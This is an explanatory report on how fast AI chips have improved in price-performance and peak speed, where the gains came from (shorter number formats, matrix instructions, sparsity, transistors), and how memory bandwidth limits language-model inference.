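Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the TPP of the P100, the company's leading chip in 2016, and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Its price-performance is therefore 37 times as high, based on Epoch AI's unrounded figures. The P100 cost $5,700 at launch, or about $7,700 in 2025 dollars, which puts the GB300 at roughly $42,000.

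Over nine years, this works out to annual growth of 80% in performance, 21% in price and 49% in price-performance. The price-performance figure matches the trend in the spending series, but partly by luck, since choosing different years would have changed either number.

Chip price-performance did not improve faster with Blackwell than it had before. On the same data, the H100 at its 2023 price offered about 13 times the price-performance of the P100, a gain of roughly 53% a year over about six years. The GB300 offers about 2.9 times the price-performance of the H100, or roughly 42% a year over about three years. The average jumped in 2024–2025 because so many buyers switched to Blackwell within a year.

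Estimates that start from earlier years are lower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has improved by 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a similar figure for leading data-centre chips.

The method behind the 30% figure differs from the one behind the 49% figure. Epoch AI took the price of a complete server with eight GPUs and divided it by eight, so the price of each GPU includes its share of the other parts. It adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices, and it compared chips at launch without weighting them by sales. Because of these differences, the increase from 30% to 49% is weak evidence that progress has accelerated.

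### How the number format changes the result

TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, so it understates the gain for neural networks that work just as well with shorter numbers. The P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has four, so a 200-fold rise in TPP means an 800-fold rise in operations per second, or nearly 150-fold per dollar. Training often needs longer numbers than inference (running a finished model), because rounding errors can make the resulting model less accurate.

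For scientists whose programs need long numbers, however, TPP overstates a chip's speed. The H100 performs about a fifteenth as many ordinary 32-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying its 32-bit speed by 32 gives only about 13% of its official TPP.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* shows only peak 32-bit performance per 2024 dollar of purchase price. It includes GPUs used to train models with over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPUs designed for machine learning. The data come from Epoch AI, so the chart isn't an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates.

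A chart of 32-bit speed leaves out most of what makes a modern AI chip fast. Epoch AI found in 2023 that with tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, AI chips performed on average about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones, and about 13 times as many 8-bit ones. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take about seven years at the rate 32-bit speed was growing.

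The number format can change which of two chips offers more performance per dollar. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the best 32-bit price-performance in the 2023 data, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many 4-bit operations per dollar.

Both TPP and the 32-bit chart use peak speeds from specification sheets. Training runs achieve 20% to 70% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's 2023 report. If a new chip has twice the peak speed of an old one, but training runs achieve 35% of the peak on the new chip and 50% on the old one, the new chip is 40% faster in practice.

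Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips.

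### AI GPUs against other GPUs

At a fixed number format, AI hardware has improved hardly any faster than other GPUs. Epoch AI's 2023 report compared 47 AI chips with 1,948 other GPUs. Peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years in both groups. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for AI GPUs and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, which is growth of 39% and 32% a year. The doubling time for AI GPUs could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 years, so the difference in price-performance growth may not be real.

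Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* had reached much the same result with 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all of them and every 2.07 years for the 26 that AI researchers commonly used, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Another explanation in the study is that AI laboratories, which spent more on GPUs over time, may have moved from mid-range GPUs to the best ones. The GPUs they used would then have improved faster than GPUs as a whole, even if every part of the market advanced at the same rate.

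In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) later found a similar pace for 16-bit numbers, estimating that AI chips' performance grew 36% a year, with tensor cores and new formats adding further gains. However, when Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated growth of only about 20% a year in raw operations per second, excluding those additions. Because estimates from the same institute differ this much, the growth rate for a fixed number format is less certain than any one estimate suggests.

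These findings narrow the fast-lane claim but don't refute it. Thompson and Spanuth compared specialised chips with CPUs, and a GPU is a specialised chip whether it runs neural networks or video games. At 32-bit precision, the price-performance of all GPUs grew by about 33% a year. Epoch AI compares this with an estimate by AI Impacts, a research group, that CPU price-performance had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or 35% a year. GPUs thus improved at roughly the same rate as CPUs once had.

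This evidence suggests that anyone whose program ran well on a GPU benefited from the faster improvement in hardware, including a physicist using 32-bit numbers. AI also gained from shorter number formats and tensor cores, which a program that needs exact 32-bit arithmetic can't use. But the comparison with other GPUs ends in 2021, before spending on AI chips rose sharply, and the two groups may have diverged since.

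### Nvidia's prices and Google's costs

Google's TPU v6e has the best price-performance in Epoch AI's series, at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. That is about six times the H100's figure and 2.5 times the GB300's. But the series uses sale prices for Nvidia's chips, which include Nvidia's profit, while for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay more than Google and Amazon do.

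Seller margins could account for the whole price-performance gap between the v6e and the GB300. Nvidia would close it by selling the GB300 at about 40% of its current price. Epoch AI estimates that the components in four designers' AI chips, including memory and assembly, cost about $53 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the 24 chips in the price series. The two totals don't cover exactly the same companies, but they suggest that components make up only about 27% of what buyers pay. The rest has to cover chip design and software as well as profit.

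Margins have much less effect on the growth rate as long as they stay the same. The trend fitted to only the five Nvidia product lines that Epoch AI lists separately is 48% a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips. So the low prices of Google's and Amazon's chips raise the average but don't explain its growth.

A change in margins would matter more. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices by 20%, the price-performance of its chips would rise by 25% without any technical progress. Intel's shrinking markups similarly lowered CPU prices in the 1990s.

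### How far AI chips have pulled ahead of CPUs

Epoch AI's series measures what a dollar buys. The closest equivalent for CPUs is the growth of about 23% a year for a buyer with a fixed budget, from the regressions by Byrne and colleagues. By that estimate, AI chips gain about 21% on CPUs each year (1.49/1.23). They gain about 37% by the official price index, which puts CPU growth at 9%. GPUs at a fixed 32-bit format gain only 8% and 22%, respectively. On the fixed-budget estimate, more than half of the AI chips' yearly lead therefore disappears when the number format stays the same.

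These gaps are rough because the periods barely overlap. The CPU figures also come from timing real programs, while those for GPUs and AI chips are peak speeds. If CPU price-performance grew by the 72% a year that Byrne and colleagues' price index implies, and kept growing at that rate, AI chips would have no lead in price-performance growth. That seems unlikely, since the same regressions imply much slower growth for a buyer with a fixed budget.

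| Hardware and yardstick | Period | Growth in speed per chip | Growth in speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, whole-number tests | 2005–2016 | 17–25% | – |
| CPUs, official price index | 2008–2013 | – | 9% |
| CPUs, buyer with a fixed budget | 2009–2013 | – | 23% |
| CPUs, price index of Byrne and colleagues | 2009–2013 | – | 72% |
| All GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 35% | 33% |
| GPUs used for AI, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 41% | 40% |
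| Nvidia's P100 to GB300, TPP | 2016–2025 | 80% | 49% |
| All AI chips bought, TPP | 2023–2025 | – | 49% |

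## Where did the gains in AI chips come from, and can they be repeated?

Nvidia's best chip for inference in 2023 was about a thousand times as fast as its best in 2012. Most of that gain came from storing numbers with fewer bits and from circuits that multiply whole matrices at once. Neither source can add much more, because a number needs at least one bit and matrix circuits have already removed most of the overhead of older chips. Smaller transistors, larger packages and better connections between chips can still help, but they bring smaller gains or cost more.

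### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the peak speeds of Nvidia's leading chips over a decade and splits the gain into four factors. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 could perform 4,000 trillion, each in a number format suitable for inference. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the series to the B200, a Blackwell chip.

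| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 (10 years) | K20X to B200 (12 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex (mainly matrix) instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Larger die area | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the peak speeds | 1,015 | 5,076 |

Multiplying the factors together gives almost the right totals. A thousandfold gain in ten years is a doubling every year. Without the gains from number formats, it would be 62.5-fold, or 51% a year. Without the gains from complex instructions as well, it would be fivefold, or 17% a year. Smaller transistors alone account for about 10% a year.

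The 51% figure depends on how much of the gain is credited to smaller number formats. If each halving of the number of bits only doubles the speed, as it does on the H100 between 16 and 8 bits, the move from 32 bits to 8 accounts for a factor of four. That leaves a factor of 250 for everything else, or 74% a year. Dally's factor of 16 is closer to the saving in the multiplier circuit itself.

All these figures describe peak speed per chip. Dally estimates that energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the 12 years, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the newest chip uses about four times as much power as the oldest.

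### Shorter numbers

A chip multiplies two binary numbers by long multiplication. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 8 × 8 = 64 of these small products, while two 4-bit numbers need only 16. Halving the number of digits therefore shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its area.

Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process roughly follow this rule. A multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers takes up 282 square micrometres and one for 32-bit whole numbers takes up 3,495, which is 12 times as much, while the rule predicts 16. Multipliers for floating-point numbers fit the rule better. These numbers work like scientific notation, so the chip multiplies only their significant digits and adds the exponents. A 16-bit number has 11 significant binary digits and a 32-bit number has 24, so the rule predicts a ratio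 of (24/11)², or 4.8, and the actual ratio is 4.7.

The rest of the chip shrinks less. The area of a whole-number adder and the amount of data the chip has to move grow only in proportion to the number of digits. The chip also keeps its running totals in a longer format so that rounding errors don't build up. As a result, going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the peak speed of Nvidia's GB200 and triples that of the GB300, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025).

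NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit format. It has one bit for the sign and three for the size, so it can represent only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover other ranges, the chip stores an 8-bit scale factor for every block of 16 numbers. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02, and 0.12 becomes 6. A value of 0.045 becomes 2.25, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.04. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. An unusually large number raises the scale factor for the whole block, which can make smaller numbers round to zero. If the largest number were 1.2, for example, the scale factor would be 0.2 and the 0.045 would round to zero as well.

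Nvidia went from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones in three halvings over 12 years. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and they would save less than the earlier ones because the scale factors also take up space. An NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale factor. With the same kind of scale factor, a 2-bit number would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number 1.5. Going from NVFP4 to 1-bit numbers would therefore cut memory use by a factor of three, compared with a factor of seven for the move from 32 bits to NVFP4.

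Chips could still improve without using fewer bits per number, by changing which values those bits represent. Dally proposes storing each number's logarithm. The chip can then multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms, which takes a much smaller circuit. The values are also evenly spaced in percentage terms, which reduces the worst rounding error to 9% for a 4-bit number, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format and 33% for whole numbers. Addition becomes harder because the chip must first convert the logarithms back into ordinary numbers. Dally's design does part of that conversion once, at the end of a long sum, instead of at every step.

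### Training with 4-bit numbers

Training needs longer numbers than inference because it makes a vast number of tiny corrections to a network's parameters, and rounding can erase a correction or push many of them in the same direction. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on a 2025 method called Quartet, which found that rounding while the network computes its output makes its parameters less effective, much as if it had fewer of them. The research also found that a consistent bias in the corrections makes the training data less effective.

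In a 2025 study, Nvidia trained a language model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) using the 4-bit format NVFP4, and compared it with the same model trained at 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher for most of the training and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end.

The test scores hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The average for mathematics rose from 86.2% to 86.9%, while coding fell from 59.5% to 56.7%. Nvidia suspects that the fall in coding is partly noise. If so, small gains elsewhere could be noise too.

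Several techniques made this possible. Before rounding some of the blocks, the software mixes the numbers within each block, which spreads a large value over all of them. The multiplication later cancels the mixing. The software also rounds the corrections up or down at random. For example, 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 the rest of the time, so the errors average out.

Even so, training failed when every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters) used 4 bits. Nvidia kept 16% of these layers at 16 bits and the main copy of the parameters at 32 bits. Such exceptions limit the speed-up. If the 16-bit layers account for 16% of the work and a GB200 does the rest four times as fast, the linear layers together run 1/(0.16 + 0.84/4), or 2.7, times as fast as they would at 16 bits. On a GB300, which does 4-bit work six times as fast, the figure is 3.3.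 The study tested the model's quality and did not focus on running time.

Agrusa and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, later compared several 4-bit methods and combined the best parts of each. They trained two models on a trillion tokens, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% higher for the larger one. Compared with Nvidia's 2025 method, the combined method narrowed the gap with 16-bit training by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively.

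Closing a loss gap of about 1% takes much more than 1% extra computation, because loss falls slowly as training grows. As a hypothetical example, if doubling the training computation lowered the loss by 4%, closing a 1.2% gap would take about 23% more computation. Four-bit training would still be worthwhile at the speed-ups above, but the extra computation would offset part of the gain.

The experiments also give little reason to expect an easy move to 2 bits. Even with the improved method, the 8-billion-parameter model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers used 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that the final layers need more than 4 bits of precision, no matter how well the software reduces the errors. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short,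 successful test of a 2-bit method would prove little. These studies don't show how even 4-bit training performs at the size of the largest commercial models.

### Matrix instructions

A chip uses energy on every instruction before it does any arithmetic, because it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the input numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per GPU instruction, whatever the instruction does.

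| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total energy |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four 16-bit multiplications, added together | 6 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 16% |

(Dally prints 2,000% and 500% for the first two rows, where he divides the overhead by the arithmetic alone.)

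If each multiplication and addition inside the 16-bit matrix instruction also takes 1.5 picojoules, the instruction performs about 73 of them. Including its share of the overhead, each then uses 1.9 picojoules instead of 31.5, a 16-fold saving. Chip designers can't make that saving again, because removing all the remaining overhead would make the matrix instruction only 1.3 times as efficient.

CPUs waste a lot of energy on work other than arithmetic. Dally cites a measurement of 250 picojoules for one instruction on a phone-type CPU, while adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes only 0.032 picojoules. Moving a suitable program from a CPU to a specialised chip can therefore greatly improve efficiency the first time.

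### Google's first TPU

Google's first TPU shows how large that jump can be. In 2013, Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks for speech recognition. It designed, built and installed a custom chip in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the result.

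The chip's main part is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The chip first loads a block of the network's parameters into the grid, one for each multiplier. Input numbers enter from the left and move one step across each clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies the passing input by its own parameter, adds the result to a running total and passes the total on. This lets the chip read an input from its internal memory once and use it 256 times. The 65,536 multipliers each perform two operations 700 million times a second, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second.

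On six programs that represented 95% of Google's inference work, its TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU of the same period, and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Better transistors cannot explain this, because Google made the TPU on a 28-nanometre process, the same as the GPU's and older than the CPU's 22-nanometre one. The TPU was also at most half the size of the CPU.

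The well-known comparison of Google's TPU with seven years of progress concerns energy efficiency. In May 2016, Jouppi wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that the TPU delivered about ten times the performance per watt, roughly equal to seven years or three generations of Moore's law. If efficiency doubles every two years, a tenfold gain (3.3 doublings) takes 6.6 years. According to TechRadar's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit explained*, Google later explained that it meant a specialised chip performed about as well as a general-purpose one would with transistors three generations better, and that it had not moved Moore's law forward.

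The TPU delivered seven years of progress at once, but that doesn't mean chips will improve faster every year. Its control circuits took up only 2% of its area, so its successors could gain almost nothing by removing more of them. It had also already dropped to 8-bit numbers. Faster memory was the one obvious improvement left. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for data, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the GPU's faster memory would have raised the TPU's advantage to 30- to 50-fold.

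### Skipping zeros

Many parameters in a trained network are close to zero, and setting them to zero often does little harm. This saves time only if the chip skips the multiplications by zero, which is hard when the zeros are in random places because the chip must first find them. Nvidia's solution, called structured sparsity, is a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring parameters must be zero. The chip stores only the other two, along with their positions, and skips half of the multiplications.

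This doubles the peak speed only for networks with that pattern. Dally's figure of 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H100 includes the doubling. Without it, the gain over the K20X is about 500-fold, or 86% a year.

A pattern with three zeros in every four parameters could double the speed again, but the network would have to work with only the remaining quarter. Dally also suggests skipping zeros among the activations, the intermediate results a network computes for each input. Those zeros change with every input, so the chip would have to find them while it runs. Sparsity therefore leaves more room for improvement than number formats do, but each further step is harder to achieve.

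### Smaller transistors and larger packages

Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process during the decade in Dally's first breakdown, but he credits that change with only a 2.5-fold gain. Since the end of Dennard scaling, heat has kept designers from using all the extra transistors at full speed.

Designers can also use more silicon. The machines that project circuit patterns onto a wafer can expose only a limited area at a time, so a single die (one piece of silicon) cannot be much larger than 800 square millimetres. The B200 therefore joins two dies of the maximum size with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, so software can treat them as one GPU.

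A second die doubles the speed of the product, but it also doubles the silicon and adds to the power bill, so it improves speed per chip much more than speed per dollar. Dally's chart shows a fivefold increase from the H100 to the B200, from 4,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second, but the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B200 reaches 10,000 trillion, or 2.5 times the H100's speed. Each of its two dies is therefore only 25% faster than the H100's single die.

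### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argued that specialised chips depend on better transistors far more than their designers' successes suggest. There are only so many good ways to turn one calculation into a circuit. Once designers have found them, the chip can improve only with more or better transistors.

To test this, they needed to separate good design from good transistors. They collected the specifications of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and built a model of how much work a chip could do given its manufacturing process, size, clock rate and power. They then defined the "chip specialization return" as

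return = measured gain ÷ gain that the model expects from the transistors

If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors alone would make it eight times as fast, the return is the ratio of the two, 1.25. Researchers applied this measure to four kinds of chip and projected how much further each could improve on a 5-nanometre process, which they expected to be the last.

| Chips | Measured gain in speed | Return on specialisation | Projected further gain |
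|---|---|---|---|
| Custom video decoders | up to 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest chips | 3- to 130-fold |
| GPUs running video games | up to 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4- to 2.5-fold |
| Reprogrammable chips running neural networks | about 9- and 24-fold for two networks | up to 6 | 2.1- to 3.4-fold |
| Custom Bitcoin miners | about 600-fold | about 2 | 2- to 20-fold |

Bitcoin mining fits the argument best. Moving from a CPU to a custom chip made mining enormously faster, and custom chips then became 600 times as fast. Better transistors account for a factor of about 300 in that 600-fold gain, because designers soon ran out of ways to improve a circuit with one fixed function. The higher end of the range for projected gains assumes that speed keeps rising in proportion to what the transistors can do, while the lower end assumes that each further improvement in transistors adds less speed.

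Neural networks were the exception. Their return rose as high as six because researchers were still finding better methods, although it did not rise further among the fastest designs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured. Their evidence covered only four years and only reprogrammable chips, which are slower than GPUs or TPUs, so it did not include the matrix instructions that had just appeared in Nvidia's GPUs.

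Dally's breakdown and Fuchs and Wentzlaff's analysis agree fairly well about transistors. Dally credits smaller transistors with a factor of only 2.5 in Nvidia's thousandfold gain. For a chip that draws 300 to 700 watts, Fuchs and Wentzlaff's fitted curves imply that processes of 5 to 10 nanometres allow 2.3 to 3 times as much switching per second as processes of 28 to 32 nanometres. The rest of Nvidia's gain came mostly from number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity, which count as returns on specialisation. Video games could use few of these, so graphics performance stayed close to what the transistors allowed.

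If the argument holds for AI, returns should level off once designers have taken those steps. The gain of only 25% per die at 8 bits from the H100 to the B200 is consistent with this, though a single generation is weak evidence. The projected date of the wall was clearly too early. Manufacturers have gone beyond 5 nanometres, and designers have put several dies in one package to get around the size limit that the projection assumed.

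### Whole racks and joint design

The main argument against this pessimism is that performance now depends on more than the individual chip. Large models need many chips at once. Dally estimated in 2023 that a single copy of GPT-4's parameters would fill 20 GPUs. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, and they sit idle while they wait. Better packaging, networks and software can reduce the waiting even if the arithmetic circuits stay the same.

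Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, each with a fast connection to every other, whereas an ordinary H100 server contains eight GPUs. The rack's peak of 1.4 million trillion 4-bit operations per second is 72 times that of one chip, so the design adds no arithmetic speed, but it lets programs use more of the speed the chips already have. Nvidia advertises a 30-fold gain in inference for Blackwell, far above the fivefold gain in peak speed. The extra gain must come from memory, communication and software, but as a seller's claim, the figure probably reflects a favourable workload.

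These gains are also limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for training runs. Reaching 100% would therefore make a run at 20% five times as fast, but a run at 70% only about 1.4 times as fast.

The gains in Google's eighth generation of TPUs, from 2026, also came from a mixture of sources. A full system of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, which are designed for training, delivers nearly three times the computing power of a system from the previous generation, Ironwood, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. But the 8t introduces 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles its speed, according to The Energy Mag's *Google Announces New Eighth-Gen TPUs, Splitting Architecture to Power "Agentic Era"*. If the comparison is between the 8t's 4-bit speed and Ironwood's 8-bit speed, all the other changes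 together contributed a factor of less than 1.5.

The TPU 8i, for inference, is better evidence for the reply. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. Google redesigned the network so that the longest route between two chips has less than half as many steps. It also added a circuit that combines results from many chips, which cuts the delay for that work by up to 80%. StorageReview reports that the 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as Ironwood. None of these changes depends on shorter numbers, although Google has not published how much each contributed. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that Google also claims twice the performance per watt for the new generation, partly thanks to liquid cooling.

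Software can speed up chips that are already in use. Dally's 2023 slides show Nvidia's older A100 running standard training tests up to 2.5 times as fast as at its first submission, with no change to the hardware. Larger gains often require a different algorithm. Dally, Turakhia and Han explain in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that arithmetic on a specialised chip takes almost no resources compared with fetching data from distant memory. A method that does more calculations but needs less data can therefore be the better choice, though each such change takes new research.

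### How much is left

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, reports that Dally expects rapid gains to continue despite the weakening of Moore's law. In his 2024 talk, Dally estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could improve the energy efficiency of hardware about tenfold. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and more specialised models, but that gain would come from software rather than chips.

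Some of the evidence for a tenfold gain comes from a small test chip that Nvidia built on a 5-nanometre process. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt using 4-bit numbers, with half the values in one of the two matrices set to zero, while Dally lists 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits. The comparison favours the test chip because it achieved that result at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly. Its clock ranges from 152 million to 1,760 million ticks per second, so at its most efficient it probably runs at about a twelfth of its top speed. A product that worked this way would need far more silicon to do the same work, which would save electricity but raise the price of the chip.

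Dally did not say when the tenfold gain would come. Nvidia's chips became 1,250 times as efficient in 12 years, or 81% a year, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take about four years. Spread over another 12 years, it would be 21% a year, not counting any gains from smaller transistors.

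## Which parts of AI's own computing improve slowly?

AI chips have improved fastest at arithmetic, and more slowly at fetching numbers from memory and exchanging results with other chips. Ordinary CPUs, which handle part of each task when an AI system uses software tools, have also improved more slowly. How fast a chatbot answers a single user, for example, depends almost entirely on memory, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would hardly improve it.

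### The roofline model

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. Engineers use the "roofline" model to work out whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits a program:

speed = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula gives a line that slopes upwards and then turns flat. Memory limits the speed of programs on the slope, and arithmetic limits those on the flat part.

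Nvidia's B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second and perform about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the doubling from skipped zeros. A program must therefore perform at least about 625 operations per byte read to reach the chip's peak speed. A program that performs 100 operations per byte can reach at most 800 trillion operations per second, or 16% of the peak.

A language model works in two phases. In prefill it reads the whole input at once, and in decode it produces the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that arithmetic often limits prefill, while memory limits decode.

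Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total. To produce one token, the chip reads every parameter once and does one multiplication and one addition with it. Reading 70 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second takes 8.75 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 114 tokens per second. The 140 billion operations take only 0.028 milliseconds, so making the chip's arithmetic ten times as fast would not raise that limit.

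In prefill, by contrast, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for every input token. With an input of 2,000 tokens, it performs 4,000 operations per byte read, and the arithmetic takes about 56 milliseconds. Generating an answer of the same length takes 17.5 seconds. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found a similar imbalance in AI agents, with decode taking 91% to 98.6% of the language models' running time.

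*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares two older language models of nearly the same design, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel CPU. The two models needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to read far more data. It generates tokens one by one, while BERT-Base processes all its tokens together.

Shorter number formats also speed up decode because the chip has less to read. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, which takes 4.5 bits per number including scale factors, the 70-gigabyte model shrinks to about 39 gigabytes and the limit rises to about 203 tokens per second. This is a 1.8-fold gain, while the same change triples a GB300's peak arithmetic speed.

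### Serving many users at once

A company that runs a model can batch its users, producing the next token for many of them in the same step. The chip still reads each parameter once, but uses it for everyone in the batch. With 100 users, the intensity rises from 2 operations per byte to 200. Each user still gets 114 tokens per second, so the chip produces 100 times as many in total. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 310 users.

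Real models gain less from batching because they keep a separate store of intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache. This saves the model from recalculating those results for each new token, but the chip has to read every user's cache at every step. If each cache takes up 1 gigabyte, a step with 100 users reads 170 gigabytes instead of 70.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second each, no caches | Tokens per second in total, no caches | Tokens per second each, 1 GB caches | Tokens per second in total, 1 GB caches |
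|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 114 | 113 | 113 |
| 10 | 114 | 1,140 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 114 | 11,400 | 47 | 4,700 |
| 300 | 114 | 34,300 | 22 | 6,500 |

With these caches, the total cannot exceed 8,000 tokens per second, because the chip must read another gigabyte for every token. A batch of 300 would also need 370 gigabytes of memory, more than a B200 has. Long documents enlarge the cache, and so do "reasoning" models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer.

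Mixture-of-experts models, another recent design, make batching less effective. They split many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts. With a single user, the chip reads far fewer parameters per token. In a batch, though, different tokens need different experts, so the chip may have to read most of them, each for only a few users. Ma and Patterson conclude that the design makes training cheaper but inference harder, because the model needs more memory and more communication between chips.

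The memory limit comes from producing tokens in sequence. Diffusion language models could avoid it because they draft many tokens together and then refine the draft in repeated passes. Of the recent trends that Ma and Patterson review, diffusion is the only one that mainly needs more arithmetic. For models that work in sequence, some companies design chips around the memory limit.

### The memory wall

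Computer scientists have worried since the 1990s that processors would improve faster than memory, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1995. Gholami and colleagues measured the gap for servers over about 20 years. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

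Part of the gain in arithmetic probably came from using shorter numbers, since the same study attributes a more than tenfold increase in speed to the move from 32 to 16 bits. Comparisons that keep the number format fixed are fairer. Ma and Patterson compare Nvidia's GPUs at 64 bits, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares them at 16 bits, from the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024.

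| Hardware | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Yearly growth in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, about 20 years | 60,000-fold | 100-fold | 73% and 26% |
| Nvidia GPUs, 64-bit, 2012–2022 | 80-fold | 17-fold | 55% and 33% |
| Nvidia A100 to B200, 16-bit | about 7-fold | about 4-fold | 63% and 41% |

Arithmetic speed is still growing faster than memory speed, but the gap is widening more slowly than the long series suggests. The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed grew about 37% a year in that series, but only 15% to 17% a year in the two newer comparisons. A program that memory limits to 7% of the A100's peak speed would run four times as fast on the B200, but would reach only about 4% of the B200's peak.

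Some of the recent growth in bandwidth came from using more memory per chip. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. One stack of the 2016 generation could deliver 307 gigabytes per second and one of the 2026 generation can deliver 2,048, so bandwidth per stack grew 21% a year. Nvidia also went from four stacks per GPU to eight, which raises the growth in bandwidth per GPU to 30% a year. The newest generation of HBM has twice as many data connections as the one before, but each is slower than the fastest of the older ones. The connections have to fit along the edge of the processor, so designers can't keep doubling their number.

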